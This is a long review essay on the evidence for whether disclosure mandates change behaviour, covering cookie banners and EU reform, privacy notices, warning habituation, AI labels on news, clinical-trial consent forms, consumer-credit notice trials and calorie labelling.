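Website visitors use cookie banners to accept or refuse small files that can track them. Many banners require an answer before the visitor can continue, so a site can log decisions from a large share of its visitors, including those who have read nothing. Unlike licence logs, which can miss people who know the terms, banner logs can count people as having chosen when they only wanted the banner to go away.

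Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different versions of a cookie notice to more than 80,000 visitors to a working German website to see whether the design changed their answers. Visitors were more likely to respond to a notice in the lower left of the screen than to one elsewhere. More of them accepted tracking when the only options were yes and no than when they had to allow each purpose or company separately. Highlighting the accept button or ticking boxes in advance also had a large effect on visitors' choices. When visitors had to tick the boxes themselves, as the EU's principle of data protection by default would require, fewer than 0.1% agreed to cookies from outside companies.

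That last figure does not reliably measure how many people object to tracking, because visitors who ignored the banner left the boxes empty, just as objectors would have. When boxes are ticked in advance, visitors who ignore the banner are counted as agreeing.

Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, used a browser extension to put their own consent banners on the sites that 40 people visited. Removing the reject button from the first screen, so that refusing took more clicks, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The answer to roughly one banner in five therefore depended on whether refusing was as easy as accepting. The group was small, but each person saw many banners.

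The privacy campaign group noyb argues that most recorded consent is of this kind. According to GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands*, noyb says 3% to 10% of users actively want tracking, while the industry obtains consent rates of up to 90% through banner design. The comparison comes from a campaigner, and it is between what people want and what they click. Some people who don't want tracking may still knowingly accept it in exchange for a free article, but a 90% consent rate isn't evidence of that when the accept button is prominent and the option to refuse is hard to find.

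A consent rate therefore reflects both visitors' preferences and the site's layout. It would be better evidence of choice if it stayed about the same when the layout changed, but in the experiments of Utz and Nouwens it changed a lot. Most visitors probably had no firm view, or none strong enough to justify an extra click. Either way, the click is poor evidence that they read the notice and made up their minds, which is what the reader route requires.

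### The EU's plan for fewer requests

The European Commission has accepted part of this criticism. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The proposal refers to "consent fatigue and the proliferation of cookie banners", as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. consentmanager's *Understanding the Digital Omnibus* lists the main measures on banners: refusing would be as easy as accepting, sites would face limits on asking again after a refusal, and a browser or operating system would send a preference signal to every site.

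The browser signal was the most ambitious of these, because one setting could have replaced many separate banners. In the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, a majority wanted to delete it by early June 2026, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *EU governments' talks on digital simplification rules fail to reach consensus*. The Council's draft of 18 June left it out. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, said this followed intense industry lobbying, with Google in a central role. According to noyb, Google argued that automatic signals could harm online advertising. CADE Project's *noyb says EU Council move could keep cookie banners in Digital Omnibus* also reports noyb's reply that users could still have consented to particular sites and purposes.

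The EU Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. If a visitor refuses cookies, a site would have to wait four months before asking again, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Sites would not need consent for cookies that measure ads matched to a page's content, or that limit how often a visitor sees the same ad. The text places no duty on browsers, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*.

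None of this is law yet. According to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, the European Parliament has more than 1,500 amendments to consider and expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which talks with the Council can begin. The package will therefore miss the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders set in March. Parliament could still try to restore the browser signal.

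The four-month wait would reduce repeat requests from the same site more than the build-up of requests from different sites. A site could still ask about three times a year if a person kept refusing, and every new site could ask once. If each site needed consent, a European who visited as many sites as McDonald and Cranor's average American would still face well over a thousand first requests a year. A browser signal would have dealt with both problems, but one screen in the browser's settings would then have set a person's answer for every site. If people treated that screen as they treat banners, its layout and default would determine many of those answers.

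## Experiments on reading, understanding and repeated exposure

Researchers can hide an outrageous clause in a contract and count how many people notice it, or give people different versions of a notice and test what they know afterwards. Unlike click logs, these experiments can show what people missed in a notice and what they would have learned from a better one.

### A first-born child as payment

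In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants were students who believed that their university was working with a new company and wanted them to evaluate the site before its launch, according to WTOP's *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices* (2016). The terms of service included clauses about sharing users' data with the National Security Agency and employers, and about handing over a first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed these clauses.

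A "quick join" option let people skip the privacy policy, and 74% took it. The policy would have taken about half an hour to read, but those who opened it spent 73 seconds on average. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent 51 seconds on average, enough to read about 5% of the text.

Nearly everyone agreed to both documents. Those who refused had spent about 30 seconds longer reading the policy and 90 seconds longer reading the terms. But 7% refused the terms and only 2% noticed the clauses, so most people who refused the terms must have had a reason other than the clauses.

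Participants who felt more overloaded by information spent less time on the terms, as disclosure fatigue would predict. However, someone who never reads terms may also call them overwhelming as an excuse.

The students had little reason to be careful, because their own university seemed to vouch for the site and no court would enforce the clause about the child. The experiment is good evidence of how people treat the terms of a new app, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat a mortgage. It may also have encouraged reading, since participants knew they were evaluating the site. About a quarter of them opened the privacy policy, whereas opening rates for online terms and policies ranged from less than 1% to roughly 20% in the earlier studies reviewed by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy.

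### Simpler notices

NameDrop's documents were long, and many reformers would expect a clearer notice to do better. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested this with an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, run by a market research firm. Its stated purpose was to support the development of treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, each respondent saw either one of six versions of the same privacy policy or a blank screen, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. One version followed all the recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type, and another followed none. The study also covered warning labels, which list only the practices that people least expect, according to Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy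 Disclosures Doesn't Help*.

Simplification had little or no effect on what respondents understood, how much they revealed or what rights they thought they had, even though the clearest version told them that the researchers would sell their answers, give them to insurance companies and not keep them secure. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton said. People who had seen a blank screen were also very pleased.

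Ben-Shahar had predicted this result in his book. To protect the study from suspicion, he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data.

The result could mean that respondents didn't read the notice, or that they read it and didn't mind. If they didn't read it, the experiment reveals little about how a clear notice affects people who do. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked 1,441 American users of social media and email to read excerpts from privacy policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's scanning of emails. Some excerpts were vague and others explicit. Participants appeared to read closely, yet the wording made no measurable difference. Many thought they had authorised practices they found highly intrusive, even when the text was too vague to say so. They seem to have relied on what they already believed about such companies.

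Other tests of simplification have had more varied results. The Behavioural Insights Team ran six online experiments commissioned by the British government, then published a guide for businesses, *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019). The guide lists shorter terms, simpler language and summary tables among the techniques with mixed evidence. The team found little or no support for emoji or for summaries that expand when the customer clicks on them.

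### The second time people see a warning

None of these experiments measures fatigue, because each participant saw the notice only once. The most direct evidence comes from studies of computer security warnings, which researchers can show repeatedly. Habituation means responding less strongly to a signal after repeated exposure to it.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling with later ones. It declined much less for a "polymorphic" warning, which the researchers had designed to change its appearance. A separate experiment that tracked mouse cursor movements also favoured the changing design. Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016), in *Your Memory is Working Against You*, reached a similar conclusion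 by tracking people's eyes.

If people recover their attention between sessions, an hour-long experiment would exaggerate the problem. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, therefore repeated the brain scans over a five-day working week. Habituation persisted, and the changing design kept its advantage throughout.

Brain activity and eye movements matter here only if they affect what people do. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, added a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on mobile devices. By the end, users heeded the standard warnings much less. Compliance fell far more slowly among users whose warnings changed in appearance, and was still high after three weeks. The BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20% gain from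 small changes in appearance.

This is the strongest evidence that repetition itself reduces attention, because the scans, eye tracking and behaviour all agree. However, it comes from one group of researchers and covers only repeated exposure to short warnings of one kind, so it doesn't measure the effect of receiving many different documents, such as privacy notices, loan forms and drug leaflets.

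Changing the design would also be awkward for many mandated disclosures, because lawmakers often prescribe a fixed format so that people know where to look and can compare products. A loan form that looked different each time might attract more attention but be harder to use. If every company varied its notices, people might also get used to the variety, and a three-week experiment with one kind of warning could not detect that.

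### Advisers who disclose a conflict

A disclosure can leave people worse off even when they notice it. Much of the discussion of moral licensing draws on a laboratory experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). One participant estimated the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. An adviser who had seen the jar close up suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

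Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who gained from a high estimate suggested about $20 when their incentive was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. Disclosure therefore added about $4 to the exaggeration. It also led the people receiving the advice to discount it more, but by less than an extra $3, so their estimates ended up higher than without disclosure.

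These advisers were dealing with strangers, had no reputation to protect and could not turn the conflict down. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, changed the last condition by letting advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, again with real money. When they had to disclose it, more of them avoided the conflict so that they could report having none. Disclosure may therefore make advice worse where a conflict is unavoidable and better where the adviser can give it up. A doctor can stop accepting gifts from drug companies, but a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation cannot easily remove that incentive. For advisers who can give up the conflict, disclosure works as it does for companies, by changing the behavior of whoever has to disclose, even if the client is bad at discounting biased advice.

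### Labels on AI-assisted news

News organisations that disclose their use of AI worry about a different backfire, a loss of readers' trust. In earlier experiments, people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the amount of detail in the label affects trust.

In one experiment, 40 people recruited around a research campus each read four short articles in each of three sessions. AI had helped produce all the articles, either by making small edits or by writing much of the text. The first session had no labels. In the other two, one group saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address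 for reporting errors.

After each article, participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, and could spend a token to see its source. At the end of each session they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| Measure | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles, out of 15 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
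| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The loss of trust was narrower than the title suggests. The detailed label lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones, and trust in the outlet barely changed. The fall in subscriptions was statistically clear only when AI had written much of the text.

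Source checking rose with both labels, but this is harder to interpret. Everyone read the unlabelled articles first, so some of the increase may reflect growing familiarity with the tokens. Eight people said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article. In interviews, 22 participants mentioned interest in the topic as a reason for checking and 19 mentioned trust. The comparison between the two labels is sounder because assignment was random, but the subscription rates imply groups of only 16 and 18 people. The labels also differed in content, not just length. For example, the detailed label for lightly edited articles mentioned help with structure and fact-checking, which the short one did not.

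Prajod and colleagues excluded six of the original 40 participants from the analysis because they said in interviews that they had not noticed or read the label in at least one session, despite instructions to read it before the article. Ordinary readers, who get no such instructions, would presumably miss it more often.

Whether lower trust counts as a failure depends on whether the label is meant to serve readers or publishers. If a reader learns that a machine wrote most of an article, trusts it less and checks the source, the reader has used the information sensibly, but the outlet may lose a subscriber. Although about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed label, a publisher that wanted to protect its subscriptions would choose the single-line label.

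Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, proposes other designs based on the same 34 people. Several participants wanted a short label with an icon that opens the details. Another suggestion was a single statement for the whole outlet instead of a notice on every article. The experiment has not shown that readers would click on the icon, and the record of online licences gives little reason to expect it. Most such labels are voluntary for now, since the EU's AI Act exempts text that a human editor has reviewed, but 24 of the 34 participants wanted governments to regulate them.

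### What people understand when they join a medical trial

Someone who joins a medical trial has much more at stake than someone who signs up for an app or reads an article. The law and research ethics require researchers to explain the study before the person joins, usually through a long consent form and a conversation.

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of what people knew about the trials they had joined. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 67% understood the risks and side effects, but only 55% could name at least one risk. About 53% understood what a placebo, or dummy treatment, was, and 52% understood randomisation, the use of chance to decide who receives which treatment. The gap in understanding randomisation is serious because a patient who doesn't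 know about it may think a doctor chose the treatment as the best one for them.

The analysis showed no improvement in understanding over 30 years. Forms may have become clearer while trials became more complicated. The analysis may also have been too weak to detect a modest gain.

The averages depend heavily on how researchers tested understanding. People did worse on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, where they could guess. Some studies tested people months or years later, when they might have forgotten what they once understood. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) looked at 14 studies with published questionnaires and found that understanding of randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%.

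People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In one of those studies, of 105 patients in Argentina, more than four-fifths recalled reading the whole consent form and 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high on a test. Asking patients whether they feel well informed is therefore no substitute for testing them.

### Raising understanding

These figures describe ordinary practice and don't show that patients can't understand more. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, all tested in randomised trials.

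More discussion improved understanding in three of the six trials that tested it. Cancer patients who received an extra phone call from a nurse answered 83% of questions correctly, while those who did not receive one answered 66% correctly. In India, however, parents of malnourished children scored 73% whether a nurse explained the study to them in a group or individually. On average, more discussion raised understanding, although the review's abstract and main text give different figures for the gain. Repeated testing may also help. Elderly volunteers who retook a quiz when they got answers wrong scored 89%, compared with 69% for others, but some of that gain may have come from learning the quiz.

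Video and computer presentations produced a clear improvement in only five of 16 trials. More recent results for electronic consent are somewhat better. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* reviewed 20 comparisons with paper forms and found that understanding was either better with the electronic version or not significantly different.

*Medical graphics to improve patient understanding and anxiety* describes a trial with 301 elderly patients awaiting a heart-valve procedure, some with impaired thinking or memory. Those who received a comic as part of the consent process answered an average of 12.8 of 14 questions correctly, compared with 11.3 in the control group. The gain was largest among the cognitively impaired, and patients who saw the comic were also less anxious afterwards.

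Results like these count against the strongest version of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, that disclosure inherently fails. But most mandates require less than a phone call from a nurse, and if a law requires only a signed form, the discloser has little reason to pay for the call.

### From online panels to real patients

Better consent forms seem to be the cheapest remedy, but testing them with simulated decisions can be misleading. Nishimura and colleagues measured gains in standard deviations, which allows comparison between tests with different scoring. Improved forms raised understanding by 2.23 standard deviations, a very large gain, when people imagined joining a trial. When people were deciding about a real trial, the gain was 0.57, and the data were also compatible with no gain.

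Two large experiments show the same contrast. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) asked 334 members of an American online panel to imagine they were considering a stroke-prevention trial, and each read a long, medium or short form. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) studied 4,229 people who had signed up for an actual HIV treatment trial in 21 countries. Each of the 154 sites was randomly assigned to use the standard form or a much shorter one.

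| Form | Words | School grade needed to read it | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel, long | 7,080 | 10.7 | 9.2 of 14 |
| Online panel, medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 11.1 of 14 |
| Online panel, short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 9.7 of 14 |
| HIV trial, standard | 5,927 | 10.3 | 13 of 16 |
| HIV trial, concise | 1,821 | 9.2 | 13 of 16 |

On the panel, the medium form did clearly better than the other two. In the HIV trial, cutting more than two-thirds of the words made no measurable difference to understanding. About 82% of people with the standard form and 80% with the concise one knew that chance would decide when they started treatment. Fewer people found the concise form too long, so it saved them some trouble.

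Differences in wording may explain part of the contrast. The panel's medium form used much simpler language than the long one, whereas the concise HIV form was only about one school grade easier to read than the standard version. Grady and colleagues report that sponsors and review committees resisted deeper changes. The panel's short form was as simple as the medium one but left out too much, which suggests that plain wording matters more than brevity.

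Conversation with staff probably explains more. The panel had only the form, and timers on each page encouraged people to read it. In the HIV trial, staff also explained the study, which usually took an hour or more at nearly half the sites. A patient who learned about randomisation from a nurse could answer the question about it whichever form they had signed. The panel experiment is therefore a better test of the form itself, while the HIV trial is a better test of what changing the form achieves in a clinic.

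Despite the high stakes and a long conversation, nearly one in five participants in the HIV trial did not know how the researchers would assign their treatment. Yet staff at 84% of the sites thought that their average participant understood the study very well. At sites that always posted the form to participants before the visit, 86% answered the randomisation question correctly, compared with 78% elsewhere. The sites had chosen their own practice, so better organised clinics may account for some of the difference.

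Results from students and panels therefore need different corrections depending on the question. Experiments such as NameDrop probably understate how carefully people read before a major decision, because the participants had almost nothing to lose. Tests of improved forms tend to overstate the benefit, because in real life people also hear explanations from staff, friends or salespeople. The findings apply best to decisions as quick and solitary as the experiment, such as accepting app terms or responding to cookie banners. Borrowers, however, risk real money and often deal with someone who profits from the sale, so randomised trials with actual borrowers are a much better guide to the effects of credit disclosures.

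## Field trials and natural experiments in consumer credit

Lenders record what each customer borrows, pays in fees and fails to repay. Researchers with access to those records can check whether customers behaved differently in the few months after a notice, without asking whether they read or understood it. Some of the studies below are field trials, in which lenders sent different notices to randomly chosen customers. One is a natural experiment, in which a change in the law determined who received the notice.

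### The cost of a payday loan in dollars

A payday loan is an advance of a few hundred dollars due on the borrower's next payday. The usual American fee is $15 to $17 for each $100, a yearly rate of more than 400%. Many borrowers can't repay on time, so they pay the fee again to extend the loan.

Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether better information would lead payday borrowers to borrow less. They worked with a large lender at 77 stores in 11 states. The lender's clerks normally hand over the cash in an envelope with the due date written on it. For two weeks in 2008, each store changed envelopes from day to day in random order, using either the usual envelope or one of three that carried a message about cost. Some borrowers also received a savings planner. About a fifth of borrowers, 1,441 people, let the researchers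 see their records.

The results below come from a 2010 draft of the article and compare each group with borrowers who got the ordinary envelope. Those borrowers took out a loan in 54% of later pay periods and borrowed an average of $235 per period.

| What the borrower received | Change in chance of borrowing, per pay period | Change in amount borrowed, per pay period |
|---|---|---|
| Fees in dollars on a $300 loan, from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months, beside the cost on a credit card | −5.9 points | −$55 |
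| Yearly rate of 443%, beside the rates on a credit card, car loan and subprime mortgage | −3.5 points | −$38 |
| How many times people typically renew a loan before repaying it | −3.7 points | −$28 |
| Savings planner | −1.1 points | +$11 |

The dollar message cut the chance of borrowing by about 11%, and it was the only one with a statistically significant effect on that measure in every version of the analysis. But the differences between the three messages could be due to chance, so the trial is stronger evidence that the dollar message worked than that it worked better than the others. The estimates of amounts borrowed are also sensitive to the choice of baseline. When Bertrand and Morse used only one year of earlier borrowing, the dollar message's effect fell to $44 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

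The effect of the dollar message grew from 3.5 points in the first pay period to 6.4 in the second, perhaps because people needed time to save enough to pay off the loan. The effect showed no sign of fading over the roughly four months of records.

The message corrected a common mistake. In a phone survey of 185 borrowers, most of those who estimated the cost of borrowing $300 for three months gave the fee for a single pay period. Many also confused the fee with the yearly rate, which they put at about 15%.

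Borrowers might have switched to another lender, whose records the researchers couldn't see. Bertrand and Morse therefore looked at stores with few or no competitors nearby and found an effect just as large, though these groups contained only 66 and 245 people.

A law requiring such envelopes might have a different effect, because lenders could respond to it, for instance by training clerks to play down the message or by cutting fees. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) considers this a serious limit on how far the result generalises, since the trial held the lender's behaviour fixed. Any trial that randomises notices among one company's customers has this limit. If the company improved its product because of the notice, customers in both groups would benefit, and comparing them would not reveal the improvement. Such trials can therefore test whether disclosure works by changing what readers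 do, but not whether it works by changing what companies do.

### Seven letters to Mexican cardholders

Credit card holders in Mexico seemed to have even more to learn. Among the riskiest third of cards at one large bank, the average interest rate was 44% a year and the average debt was about two months of the holder's income. Only 3% of the customers surveyed claimed to know their exact rate. On average, respondents thought clearing the debt with minimum payments would take 13 months, when it would have taken 27.

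Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017), in *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, sampled 167,190 risky credit card accounts at one bank. In February 2011 the bank sent one of seven letters to each of 77,175 randomly chosen accounts, and nothing extra to the rest. Two letters contained facts that American law requires on card statements: the interest rate, and the number of months that minimum payments would take to clear the debt. The other five compared customers with similar people or warned them about overconfidence. All of them were simple, with the key figure in very large type.

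The following results are for March 2011, when average debt was 17,391 pesos and 18.3% of accounts were overdue. An asterisk marks effects that, considered individually, are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Letter | Change in debt, pesos | Change in share overdue |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | −35 | 0 |
| Months to clear the debt | +43 | 0 |
| "High risk" of default, shown on a thermometer | −233* | −1.5 points* |
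| "Low risk" of default, with congratulations | +4 | +1.4 points* |
| Debt above that of similar people | −104 | −0.2 points |
| The same, with advice on reducing it | −29 | +0.2 points |
| Warning that people overestimate how fast they will repay | −126* | −0.2 points |

The interest rate letter had almost no effect, and the sample was large enough to rule out a fall in debt of more than about 1%. The letter about repayment time may have done harm. Among customers who regularly paid interest, it raised the share overdue in April by 1.1 percentage points, possibly because some gave up when they saw how long repayment would take.

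The thermometer letters had the largest effects on late payment. Customers whom the bank called high risk fell behind less often, and those it congratulated fell behind more often. But even the high-risk letter reduced debt by only 1.3%, and no letter had a measurable effect after April. The warning had an even smaller effect on debt, which could easily be due to chance given the number of comparisons.

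A single letter might be too little, so Seira and a colleague ran a further trial at two other banks, this time with ordinary customers. Some customers received a table of rival cards' interest rates and fees once, and others received one every month for seven months. Neither schedule changed debt or late payment. The trial can't show whether attention declined with repeated letters, because there was no initial response that could have weakened.

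A letter with a tiny effect can still be worth sending if it is cheap. The high-risk letter cost 2.5 pesos to print and post, and raised the bank's profit by 285 pesos per customer. The low-risk letter, which the bank had proposed, lost money.

### Fee limits and a disclosure in the same law

The US Credit CARD Act of 2009 limited fees and required a new disclosure. From February 2010, a bank could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed in advance to such fees. From August 2010, late fees usually could not exceed $25. Statements also had to show how long the debt would last, and what it would cost in total, if the customer made only minimum payments. Beside those figures, banks had to print the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months.

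Card borrowing was changing anyway after the financial crisis, so Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, used small business cards as the comparison group. The same banks issue these cards and check applicants' personal credit scores in the same way, but the Act did not cover business cards. If fees fell by three points on consumer cards and one point on business cards, for example, this method would attribute the two-point difference to the Act. It assumes the two kinds of card would otherwise have changed in the same way, as they had before the Act. The data covered 160 million accounts at the eight largest banks.

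| Part of the Act | Measured effect | Estimated saving across the US, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fees | Fees fell by 1.6% of the amount borrowed | $11.9 billion |
| Repayment disclosure | The share of accounts paying about the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 points, from 5.3% | At most $57 million |

The fee limits saved borrowers about 200 times as much as the disclosure. The limits helped people with poor credit scores most, cutting their fees by about $58 per account per year. Over-limit fees on consumer cards dropped almost to zero in the month when banks first needed customers' consent to charge them, while those on business cards continued as before. That part of the Act changed a default rather than banning the fees, since banks could still charge customers who agreed.

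Agarwal and colleagues calculated the $57 million by assuming, generously, that everyone who switched to the 36-month payment would otherwise have paid nothing that month. Each would then save about $24 a year in interest, but only four accounts in 1,000 switched. The calculation leaves out the further savings that build up as a person's debt shrinks, so "at most" is a little too strong. Even if the true figure were ten times as large, the fee limits would still have saved about 20 times that amount.

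In the two years after the fee limits took effect, the study found no sign that banks raised interest rates to recover the lost fees or lent less, the two responses critics had predicted. Banks may have recovered some of the lost fees through interest, but the data rule out a recovery of more than 61%. Even at 61%, borrowers would have saved about $4.6 billion a year.

The study is unusually strong evidence that disclosure in credit has only a weak effect through the people who read it, because the fee limits and the repayment disclosure applied to the same banks and customers in the same economy. It is less decisive as a comparison of disclosure with other regulation. The two rules dealt with different costs, so the study doesn't show what a prominent notice about late fees would have achieved. Many customers who banked online had to open a PDF of their statement to see the repayment figures.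 The disclosure also described the customer's own repayments, which gave banks little reason to improve the card.

Fee limits may work less well in other markets. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the limits lower total costs only where competition is weak and customers pay little attention to the fee. If customers already noticed every charge, a seller forced to cut one fee would raise another price to match.

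### British trials and the Consumer Duty

The American result might reflect a badly designed notice. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, tried to improve on the design. *Helping credit card users repay their debt* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial with nearly 30,000 customers who paid their bills manually. Some statements included a graph of how long the debt would last with minimum payments and with larger ones, and one version added the cost in pounds. The figures had no effect on payments, although people in a focus group had called them "shocking".

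Personal letters and emails worked slightly better. When three lenders contacted customers whose automatic payments covered only the minimum, the customers switched between 1% and 2% of the cards to a fixed payment. The effect shrank over time, and debt did not change.

Another of the FCA's trials changed the options customers saw. One lender removed the button for the minimum amount from the screen where new customers set up automatic payments. About one card in five then had a fixed payment instead of a minimum one, a far larger effect than any of the notices had. Adams and colleagues would have judged the trial a success from these first choices alone, but after seven months customers who saw the changed screen still owed as much as the others. Those who had chosen higher automatic payments made smaller manual ones, and some people set up no automatic payment at all and then forgot to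 pay.

British policy has since moved away from prescribed wording. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to communicate in ways that let customers make informed decisions, but lets firms choose how. *CP26/15* (2026), an FCA consultation that ran from 29 April to 17 June, proposed removing detailed rules on credit advertising and relying more on the Duty. It also asked whether advertisements should still feature the annual percentage rate (APR), the standard yearly measure of a loan's cost.

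The FCA published an experiment on that question the same day. Sheth, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Disclosure Trade-off*, asked 14,766 people online to pick the cheaper of two imaginary loans, with a bonus for correct answers. Most people who saw only APRs assumed that the lower rate meant the lower total cost. That assumption gave the right answer except when the loan with the lower rate ran for longer and cost more overall, and in that case only 17% chose correctly. Adding the total amount repayable raised that share by 53 percentage points. People who were given an explanation of how APR works learned its definition but did not choose better.

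The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about letting each lender choose its own figures. When one loan showed its APR and the other its cost in pounds, correct answers on the easiest comparison fell by 40 points. As with consent forms, the gains would probably be smaller when people face a real decision. A hurried borrower would also find it harder to compare loans without a common measure.

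In response to the consultation, the trade body UK Finance welcomed more flexibility over cost disclosures, while the Centre for Responsible Credit's *Response to CP26/15* argued that high-level principles alone were failing to prevent harm and that specific APR rules should stay. The changes could also affect enforcement. Customers can sue over breaches of the advertising rules but not of the Duty, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on changes to the financial promotion rules*. The FCA would keep this right to sue for the advertising rules that remain.

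### Timing, money and a way to act

The payday envelope had the largest lasting effect of any notice in these trials. It gave the cost in dollars and added it up over several months, so borrowers didn't have to do a calculation that many got wrong. The FCA's online experiment also supports giving totals in money rather than rates. But stating costs in money can't be enough by itself, because American card statements and one version of the British graph did this and had little or no effect.

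Timing may explain more of the difference. Payday borrowers were handed the message with their cash and due date, and had to decide within weeks whether to borrow again. Cardholders can read a statement, be shocked by it and carry on without making any decision. However, no trial tested the same message at different times, so the role of timing is inferred from comparing different products.

The evidence is mixed on whether disclosure works better when borrowers have alternatives. In Mexico, the interest rate letter reduced debt by about 3% among customers who also held another bank's card and could easily move their spending. This was one of many subgroup results, so it may be due to chance. The table of rival cards had no effect even though it listed cheaper ones, perhaps because customers still had to apply for them. Most payday borrowers had little access to cheaper credit, but they could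 borrow less at the next payday, and some did.

The Mexican high-risk letter fits none of these explanations, since it included no price and offered no other product. It gave customers the bank's judgement of them, which they could not have found on a statement. A credit notice is most likely to change behaviour if it gives borrowers a personal message or a total in money just before a decision they have to make anyway. Even then, the best result so far is that people borrowed about a tenth less often. The American evidence suggests that limiting fees is a better way to reduce what borrowers pay in them.

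## Calorie labels: trials, purchase records and menus

A calorie label has advantages that most credit notices lack. It is a single number near the price, and customers see it just before a choice they have to make anyway. Restaurants can also respond by changing their food. (What menus call a calorie is strictly a kilocalorie, or kcal.)

Since 6 April 2022, England has required restaurants, cafés, pubs and takeaways with at least 250 employees to show the calories in each dish wherever customers choose their food, including on websites and delivery apps. They must also state that adults need around 2,000 calories a day, but they don't have to change any dish. Researchers have used four main kinds of evidence to judge such laws, each suited to a different question.

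| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Trials that add labels to some menus and not others | Do people choose fewer calories when a menu has labels? |
| Surveys of customers outside restaurants | Do people notice and use the labels that the law produced? |
| Purchase records | Did people buy fewer calories after the law? |
| Menu records | Did restaurants change what they sell? |

### Trials of labels

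*Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. Sixteen randomised studies with 9,850 participants measured what people chose. On average, labels cut the calories in people's choices by 1.8%, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Clarke and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as high.

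Eight studies with 2,134 participants measured what people ate and found a larger reduction, of 35 calories or 5.9%. The review rates this evidence as low-certainty because most of the studies were short laboratory experiments and some gave few details of their methods.

The figure of 11 calories depends on an assumption about how much meals vary. Like the review of consent trials, this review measured effects in standard deviations, and the combined effect was 0.06. Clarke and colleagues converted this to calories by assuming that a typical meal has 600 calories with a standard deviation of 185, and 0.06 × 185 is about 11. Where meals vary more, the same effect would amount to more calories.

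An earlier version of the review, from 2018, estimated a reduction of about 47 calories, with low certainty. Researchers used that figure to plan studies of the English law and to predict its effect on obesity.

The main search for studies ended on 2 August 2021, eight months before the English law took effect. Clarke and colleagues searched again in September 2023 but have not fully integrated the results. In one later trial, *The impact of calorie labelling and proportional pricing on out of home food orders*, labels on a simulated delivery app reduced orders by about 19 calories at a coffee shop and 54 at a fast food outlet, but had no clear effect at a sandwich shop. The participants were not spending real money, so the trial may overstate the effect, as simulated decisions about medical trials did.

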